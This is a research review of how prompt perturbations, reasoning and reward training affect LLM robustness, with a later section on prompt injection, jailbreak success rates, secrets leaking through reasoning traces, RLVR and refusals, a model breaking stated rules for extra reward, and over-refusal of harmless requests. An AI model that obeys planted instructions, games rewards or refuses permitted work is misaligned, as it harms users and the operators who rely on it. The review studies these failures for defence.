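Users rarely write the same request the same way twice. They make typos, paste in irrelevant text, ask the model to play a role, or put the question into a company template. Researchers call such a change a *perturbation* if the right answer stays the same. Many benchmarks measure how much accuracy falls under perturbations, but only a few studies compare the same model before and after reward training.

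### Typos, quotation marks and scrambled text

Small typing errors lower even strong models' accuracy by several points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They damaged words with typos or stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

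| Model | Normal accuracy | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing the prompt did little harm except to GPT-5, but Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model may be tidier than what people write. When Rabanser and colleagues used paraphrases with typos and sentence fragments, some agents had trouble.

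Damaged words lowered scores far more in programming. On HumanEval, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. It copied the damaged words from the prompt into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs could not run even when their logic was right.

To separate hard questions from harmful wordings, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts:

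$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

Each answer is scored 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the questions, and another solves every question in half of its wordings. Both have an accuracy of 50% and a total variance of 0.25, but the variance comes entirely from the questions in the first model and from the wordings in the second. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not subtract ordinary variation between runs.

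In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Their 13 transformations include inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, reversing the order of the words, interleaving two problems letter by letter, and writing the text in a zigzag on a grid. A person with pen and paper could recover the original problem from any of these versions, and the prompt explained the decoding rule when one was needed.

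The strongest of the eight models lost little, an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process most of the prompts that rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks. An operator would have to fix those refusals differently from errors in reasoning.

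Much of the open models' drop in score probably comes from difficulty decoding the text rather than solving the problem. All the models coped fairly well when words were replaced or wrapped in symbols. Qwen3 scored 0% when the transformation broke words into single letters, which is hard for a model that reads text as tokens. The models also had to decode and solve each problem within about 32,000 tokens, and running out counted as failure. Few users will transform their questions in these ways, so Brittlebench is a better guide to everyday use.

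The type of change to a prompt can matter more than a model's overall strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity. The stronger of her four models handled rewording and formatting well, but conflicting instructions eventually pushed every model below 80% of its normal accuracy. All four also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

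### Stable averages, changing answers

Irrelevant text can change many individual answers while barely changing the average, much as turning on reasoning did in Senthil Kumar's tests. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added about 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the strings and 20 with them, using ten different sets of strings.

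For question i, let Δ_i be the change in its success rate, averaged over the ten sets. *Instability* is the average size of that change, whichever way it goes:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in success rate on the tenth of questions where it drops most. Suppose that on a ten-question test, irrelevant text raises the success rate on one question from 40% to 90%, lowers it on another from 90% to 40%, and doesn't affect the other eight. Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 10% and worst-tail degradation is 50%.

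The figures below are percentages. Zhang and colleagues subtracted from the last two columns the amount that random sampling alone would produce.

| Model and test | Normal accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
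| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Nonsense raised Gemini's accuracy by 8.5 points, so the average isn't always stable either. The difference in an answer can be small. In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked for 22/2 + 9 and began with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the nonsense. Without the nonsense it then calculated 20 and corrected itself, but with the nonsense it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19.

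These changes are systematic within each model but unrelated between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's MMLU-Pro trials into two halves, the changes on each question had an average correlation of 0.73. Between different models the correlation was 0.00, so an operator can't find one model's fragile questions by looking at where another model failed. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but that didn't predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

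If anything, the instability score is too low. It averages over ten sets of strings before taking the size of the change, so a question that one set makes easier and another harder can count as perfectly stable.

### How much a reasoning trace helps

Zhang and colleagues ran these models without reasoning, or at the lowest setting available. When they asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 also became much steadier with a little reasoning, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce its worst-tail degradation any further. At high effort, its calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

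Reasoning also made answers more consistent across logically equivalent wordings. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) asked yes-or-no questions about who was in front of whom in a line of people. Each problem had a second version that replaced statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the order of the statements. With up to 1,024 people in the line, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% of the time at high reasoning effort.

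Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 answered 94.0% of the original versions correctly but only 65.0% of the equivalent ones in a separate set of problems with 2,048 people. That set also presented the problems differently, so length may not fully explain the gap.

Reasoning helped much less with typos. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a written chain of thought on prompts containing typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Across 83,870 questions, writing out the reasoning corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong. The changes to the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it.

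They conclude that reasoning weakly protects against brittleness, but even this may overstate its effect. The perturbations raised Claude's error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it. Both are increases of about a third, so reasoning made Claude more accurate but barely reduced the proportional increase in errors.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the perturbation doesn't damage the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated reasoning traces from perturbed prompts about two points lower on a 100-point scale, and higher-rated traces more often ended in a correct answer. The second finding is weak evidence because the judge saw the correct answer when rating. Still, the explanation is plausible, since a model can work through a sum again after reading nonsense, but careful reasoning won't help if a typo has made it misread the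 question.

### The same model before and after training

The benchmarks above mostly compare different models, so they can't show whether reward training made any of them robust or fragile. Golikov and colleagues suggest that training has overfitted open models to standard formatting. But one of their open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, learned by imitating another model's reasoning. They also didn't test any model as it was before reward training.

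Jiang and Zhai trained a model on the line-ordering task with GRPO and compared its consistency before and after training. Agreement between two runs of the same prompt rose from 64.8% to 93.7%. Agreement between answers to equivalent wordings rose less, from 57.3% to 73.3%.

The difference between the two kinds of agreement has a simple meaning. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability p to one wording and q to the other. Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which averages to p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). One run of each wording disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting gives

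$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If the figure for repeated runs covers both wordings equally, the average of (p − q)² rose from 0.075 before training to 0.204 afterwards, so the typical gap between p and q grew from about 27 percentage points to about 45. Wording therefore affected the model's probabilities more after training, even though its answers agreed more often overall.

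This resembles the earlier example of a model that treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently with near certainty. The weakness isn't necessarily new, since the model was close to guessing before training and the wording had little to influence. But anyone who judged the trained model by rerunning the same prompt would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

Evidence from ordinary paraphrases is less direct. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems. They gave models 16 attempts at each paraphrase and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The base DeepSeekMath-7B model solved all three paraphrases for 5% of the problems. DeepSeek's version trained with GRPO reached 20%, and a version that Li and colleagues trained only to imitate worked solutions reached 21%.

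DeepSeek built its version on its own supervised checkpoint, not the one compared here, so the figures don't isolate the effect of GRPO. They do show that a model trained only by imitation can reach the same paraphrase score. The same study includes Qwen3 models that scored 84% and 87%, but those learned from a larger model's outputs rather than from a verifier.

### Reward training on a single template

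Reward training can also make a model more sensitive to its prompt. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models on exam and medical questions about images. They then tested each version with the training template and with different templates that asked the same question. Averaging their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over seven tests gives:

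| Version | Accuracy, usual template | Accuracy, changed template |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |

The entire gain from training on one template disappeared when the template changed. Training on five templates led to slightly lower accuracy on the usual template but kept some of the gain on the others.

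Tang and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. A typical verifier gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and in the required format, such as inside a box. Suppose one policy always uses a box and another uses whatever format the prompt requests. If every training prompt asks for a box, both policies earn the same reward, so training does not favor the second. This is another tied optimum, but here the policies differ only on prompts that never appeared in training.

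Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from correct answers in the wrong place. This may not matter to a person reading the reply, but it is a failure for a program that reads the output automatically, whether the answer is wrong or just misplaced.

### Testing the effect of a persona

Many users begin a prompt by giving the model a role, such as "You are a mathematical expert". The most complete controlled test of reward training and prompt changes concerns these personas. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, define a *persona stability score* (PSS) as the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best:

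$$\text{PSS} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p}$$

where a_p is the model's accuracy with persona p. A model that scores 40% as a kindergartener and 50% as an engineer has a PSS of 0.8, and a model unaffected by personas would have a PSS of 1.

Oh and colleagues first compared public models and found that the Qwen3 family had higher scores than Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They take this as a sign that RLVR makes models more stable, but the comparison is badly confounded. The families differ in their data and training history. Of the five Qwen3 models tested, only the largest had itself gone through RLVR, and the others had learned from larger Qwen3 models. PSS also tends to be higher for more accurate models. A gap of 5 points gives a PSS of 0.95 if the best accuracy is 95%, but 0.75 if the best is 20%.

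Their second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers started every version from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it on the same GSM8K school mathematics problems, with a matched training budget. They then tested each version with 16 personas that had not appeared in training, five times per persona.

### Training as a filter on styles

Oh and colleagues explain the effect of RLVR with a simplified model in which a persona changes the style of a reply, and the style affects the chance of a correct answer. If some styles lead to correct answers more often, rewarding correct answers also makes those styles more common. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of style s becomes

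$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\big]$$

where π_ref(s) is how often the reference model used that style and μ(s) is how often the style led to a correct answer.

If β = 0.5, then e^{1/β} is 7.39. Say the model writes in a textbook style and a childlike style equally often, and its textbook replies are right 50% of the time and its childlike replies 10%. The bracketed terms are then 4.19 and 1.64, so the textbook style rises from 50% to 72% of replies. If a kindergartener persona had made 90% of replies childlike, the childlike share would fall to 78%, and the model would solve more problems but play its role less often.

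The same reasoning predicts more even accuracy across personas. If persona p originally gives accuracy μ_p, then training with that persona in the prompt gives

$$\alpha(\mu_p) = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p}{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p + 1 - \mu_p}$$

With β = 0.5, accuracy rises from 30% to 76% for one persona and from 50% to 88% for another. PSS increases from 0.60 to 0.86 because the weaker persona improves more, although a persona with 0% accuracy would stay at 0%.

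The proof covers only an ideal policy trained with the personas it will be given. It also relies on a simplified model in which style and reasoning are separable, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge isn't true in practice. Ordinary RLVR uses prompts without personas, so the filter learns mainly from the model's default styles. *PerMix-RLVR* addresses this by adding a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt for each training problem. The rest of the method, including the reward for correct answers, stays the same.

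### What the controlled test found

The table shows results on MATH500, a mathematics test harder than the training problems, and on PersonaGym, a test of role-playing. The supervised versions of the model learned to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average accuracy | PSS | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
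| Supervised | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, with personas | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

(The reported PSS is slightly lower than the ratio of the two accuracies in the table, probably because the researchers calculated it separately for each run.)

RLVR made the model only slightly more stable. The standard deviation across personas was 3.8 points both before and after training. The ratio of the worst persona's accuracy to the best's rose from 0.62 to 0.69, but average accuracy also rose by 4.3 points. If every persona had gained that amount, the ratio would have reached 0.65, so about half of its improvement reflects higher accuracy rather than a smaller effect of personas.

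Mixing personas into training had a much clearer effect. It raised the worst result by another 7 points and cut the standard deviation to 1.7, with almost no change in average accuracy. This substantially helps users who choose a bad persona, and it required no additional reward.

Judging by PSS alone would lead to the wrong choice of method. The two supervised versions scored 0.805 and 0.880, but largely because training had lowered their accuracy with the best persona to 37.2% and 35.3%. PerMix-RLVR was more accurate with its worst persona than either of them was with its best. Accuracy with the worst persona is probably more useful, since a method can't improve it by lowering accuracy with the best persona.

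A PSS of 1 is also an unrealistic target, because the best and worst of 16 noisy results will differ even if personas have no effect. For example, if random variation gives each result a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 16 equally good personas would typically span about 5 points. At an average accuracy of 47%, that span gives a PSS of about 0.89.

Role-play consistency fell from 3.19 to 3.06 with ordinary RLVR, which fits the theory that training filters out styles. It rose to 3.41 with PerMix-RLVR, which the theory doesn't explain. In the simplified model, training selects for accurate styles regardless of persona, so training with personas should also weaken role-playing, or at best leave it unchanged. Practice with persona prompts may have made the model more responsive to them. However, the differences are small, and the five repeated tests don't measure how much scores would vary between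 separately trained models.

Training by imitation can also achieve this stability. When the Llama model was trained to imitate persona-specific solutions from Qwen3-32B, it reached a PSS of 0.839 on MATH500, with 45.5% average accuracy and 40.7% with the worst persona. However, its role-play consistency was only 3.06, and the method needs a larger model as a teacher.

The benefit of ordinary RLVR also did not carry over to programming. On the easier problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, PSS fell from 0.741 to 0.721 after RLVR on school mathematics, while PerMix-RLVR raised it to 0.767. On the medium problems, both forms of RLVR appeared to raise PSS, but the models solved only about 2% of them, so a few lucky answers could explain the change.

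### Kinds of prompt change that still need a controlled test

The evidence on how training affects sensitivity to irrelevant text is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues measured the instability of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, and training on preferences between replies then raised it further. They don't report a separate effect for the RLVR stage that followed. They also measured the probability of the correct option without letting the model reason, so their results would not show any benefit from better reasoning.

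*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) added redundant conditions to reasoning problems, which markedly lowered accuracy. After training with a variant of GRPO that uses step-level self-consistency, the model did better than the original model and lost less accuracy on the altered problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make models less distracted by redundant information, but standard training that only rewards correct answers may not have the same effect.

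So far, there is a reasonable case that reward training helps when the persona changes or when a problem similar to the training data is reworded without changing its meaning, although the improvement from ordinary RLVR with personas was modest. Training on one fixed template made a vision-language model less robust to template changes. In both the persona and the template experiments, varying the prompts during training worked better than keeping them fixed, so developers have little reason not to vary them.

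These studies include no comparable test of how models handle typos, stray quotation marks and scrambled text before and after RLVR, although these changes caused some of the largest losses. A fairly easy way to start would be to run Brittlebench on Olmo's released checkpoints from just before and just after RLVR.

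## Does reasoning protect a model against hostile input?

Typos and stray quotation marks spoil answers by accident, but an attacker looks for wording that makes a model misbehave and can keep trying until something works. The attacker may be a user asking for help that the model should refuse, or someone who plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. Security researchers call the second kind of attack *prompt injection*.

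Reasoning could help because it lets a model compare a request with its rules before it answers. A customer service agent that finds "refund every order" in an attachment can work out that the instruction didn't come from its operator. But a longer reasoning trace contains more steps that hostile text can influence. The trace may include a secret even if the final answer doesn't, and an agent that uses tools while reasoning may act on a bad idea before it has finished reasoning.

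### More time to apply a rule

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used for reasoning in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They also varied the attacker's effort, for example by allowing more attempts or more hostile text. They did not train the models against these attacks.

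In one group of tasks, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. In another task, where the model read a website containing planted instructions, the success rate also fell to zero in most settings. In some cases the success rate rose at first as reasoning increased, probably because the model needed some computation to do the multiplication the attacker wanted.

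More reasoning gave the model little protection against requests for harmful information when an automated attacker could reword them. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, leaving a question that the model's policy arguably allowed it to answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than a lack of robustness. Their explanation is fair, but it means the main benefit they found applies to clear rules. A model also has to know the rule and distinguish instructions from data, and their experiments don't show that extra reasoning provides either ability.

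Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and about twice as many, 22.6, at the highest. At the three middle levels, the average ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers tried successful prompts from one level on the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

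At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases. Hägele and colleagues found a similar contrast between larger budgets and longer-than-usual traces. An unusually long trace may mean that the model is stuck. Attackers can also exploit long reasoning. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which attacks on the reasoning process itself succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80% of the time with extended reasoning.

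### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They enforced reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting off longer traces and prompting the model to continue shorter ones.

When the researchers scored only the final answer, their results largely agreed with OpenAI's. As its reasoning budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from keeping a secret in about 60% of attacks to keeping it in about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to the models having more room to recognize and apply explicit rules in the prompt.

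The two papers differ on whether the attacker can see the reasoning. OpenAI assumed in its experiments that the reasoning trace stays hidden, but open models and some commercial services show it. When Wu and colleagues scored the trace instead of the answer, more reasoning led to worse results on every test. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

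They explain this with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance that a trace of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In practice, the risk varies from token to token, but extending the trace can't undo an earlier leak.

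How much this matters depends on the attack. Leaking a password or giving detailed harmful instructions is a failure whether it happens in the reasoning trace or the final output. But a trace that discusses a planted instruction and then rejects it may do no harm, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who plant instructions mostly care about the final output.

Hiding the trace doesn't remove every risk. In a test with simulated tools, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000. In a public contest, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A developer who hides the trace and checks each tool call separately should still get most of the benefit that OpenAI found.

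*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, so extra reasoning is a poor substitute for safety training.

### Newer models with reasoning on and off

For newer models, the benefit of reasoning is much less clear. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. With reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 31.5% of attempts to hijack its browser agent succeeded, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with reasoning on and zero with it off. The safeguards mattered far more than the reasoning setting. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt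 injection*.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of another Anthropic system card, gives attack rates for agents that operate a computer. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with extended reasoning (12.0% versus 14.4%), while Mythos Preview did about the same either way (0.43% and 0.39%). These second-hand figures warrant some caution, but they show no consistent advantage for reasoning. This may be because developers now train models directly against injected instructions, which leaves less for extra reasoning to correct.

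Reasoning didn't help models detect attacks on other systems either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models to classify prompts as hostile or harmless, and every model scored better without reasoning. The reasoning budgets were small, so a larger budget might have given a different result.

### One attempt or two hundred

Most of these figures are averages, but an attacker needs only one success, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (the attacker's version of pass@k) is a better guide to the risk. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, with reasoning on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts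 failed.

The Decoder reports attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower reported rates suggest that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios but succeed within a few attempts in others.

Wu and colleagues mostly used fixed prompts and reported averages. Zaremba and colleagues came closer to measuring the worst case in one test, where they applied 35 known attacks to each of 60 harmful requests and averaged only the worst 10% of the replies. More reasoning improved this score substantially. They also used automated and human attackers that adapted to the model's replies.

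Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. The programmer Simon Willison makes this point about a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. Statistically, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of similar, independent attempts below about 0.05%, but that limit does not apply to a more sophisticated attacker. Willison (2026) still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

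### Does RLVR weaken refusals?

RLVR on mathematics or programming gives no reward for refusing harmful requests, so a model might stop refusing them. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR with 1,418 unsafe prompts from five datasets. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. They conclude that RLVR preserves a model's safety guardrails.

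The individual results are less reassuring than the average. The table shows the share of harmful replies on the largest dataset, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
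| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that started with weak guardrails. All the other RLVR models gave more harmful replies on this dataset, though only the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is clearly larger than chance would explain. RLVR did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it also changed that model's abilities much less. Its MATH500 score rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the two supervised models scored over 91%. A fairer comparison would use models whose abilities had improved by similar amounts.

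Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat a reply as following one of several possible paths, each with a success rate g and a safety rate s. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the change in average safety is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w=e^{g/\beta}$$

with both quantities calculated under the reference policy. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose 10% of paths are unsafe and β = 0.5. If safe and unsafe paths both succeed half the time, the unsafe share stays at 10%. If the unsafe paths succeed 80% of the time, it rises to 17%.

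Independence can fail badly when breaking a rule earns more reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained a model on a set of tasks, a quarter of which gave more reward for breaking a stated rule than for obeying it. On one kind of task, the trained model broke the rule and earned the extra reward in 97.9% of attempts.

The theory is also of little use for harmful requests that never appear in training, because behavior that real models learn on one kind of prompt can carry over to others, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound that doesn't assume independence, but it can be too loose to help. If training raised a model's success rate from 20% to 100% by keeping only its successful paths, the bound on the change in its safety rate would be 2, but no rate can change by more than 1.

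*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit comparing reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, found more damage. On neutral prompts, the models trained with GRPO averaged a toxicity score of 31.4%, against 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, and gave stereotyped replies 14.4% of the time, against 4.9%. However, at least one of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both studies used fixed prompts and reported averages, so resistance to a determined attacker remains largely untested.

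### Rewarding reasoning about safety

Developers can also reward safe behaviour directly. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, introduced a method called TARS and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model first learned briefly from DeepSeek-R1's traces on harmful prompts. It then trained with GRPO on a mixture of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, where the ambiguous ones sounded dangerous but were not. The reward was

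$$r = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_n & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous prompt}\end{cases}$$

Here r_f is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The safety reward r_s depends on the highest harm score that a moderation tool gives the answer. It is 1 if that score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the score, so a harm score of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness reward r_n comes from a learned reward model and lies between 0 and 1.

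The harmless prompts were essential. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts, the reward reached 0.999, but replies shrank to about 350 tokens and the model began refusing harmless requests too. A careful explanation, a blanket refusal and a blank answer can all earn the full safety reward, so this is another tied optimum. Harmless prompts break the tie because refusing them earns little reward. *Self-ReSET* (2026) similarly rewards a reply only if it meets both safety and helpfulness criteria.

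Kim and colleagues compared TARS with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning without a reasoning trace, using the same prompts. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. Because reinforcement learning without a trace used the same reward, the comparison is fairly direct evidence that reasoning helped. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, though, since reinforcement learning without a trace did better overall than supervised fine-tuning with one.

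These results are averages over four attacks, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the attack. Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without it against an attack that used the model's weights, but less safe against one that used only its replies. The weight-based attack stopped the reasoning from ending properly in 31% of the TARS model's replies. The model resisted 83.8% of attacks in those cases and 92.8% when the reasoning ended normally.

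*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on models that already reasoned at length. The reinforcement learning used a learned reward model and the same prompts as STAR-1, one of the supervised datasets. In the table, higher safety scores are better.

| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
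| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| + supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| + supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| + supervised, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| + supervised, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

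Reinforcement learning did best in every column, but its lead over STAR-1 was often small. The choice of supervised dataset mattered more, since SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe.

The training also seems to have narrowed the model's reasoning mainly on unsafe prompts, where narrowing was useful. Jia and colleagues measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a reasoning trace may change direction. In the DeepSeek model, reinforcement learning reduced this entropy from 0.24 to 0.09 on unsafe prompts but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the mathematics figure to 2.73. The measurements used traces written by the original model, so they are indirect evidence of how the trained models reason on their own.

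The researchers acknowledge they did not test targeted attacks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Without a matching test on harmless requests, we can't rule out that the safety gains come partly from indiscriminate refusal.

### The cost of refusing too much

Kini and colleagues found that models trained to reason can refuse harmless requests far more often than instruction-tuned models. They asked models to judge whether the behaviour in short, everyday scenarios was wrong, a task with no reason to refuse. Instruction-tuned models refused 0.52% of the time, models trained with GRPO 15.77%, distilled models 32.00%, and models fine-tuned on reasoning traces 82.73%.

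The GRPO models also refused too few questions about events after their training data ended. They refused 16.7% of these questions, compared with 24.5% for the instruction-tuned models. An overall refusal rate could therefore seem acceptable even if the model refuses the wrong questions.

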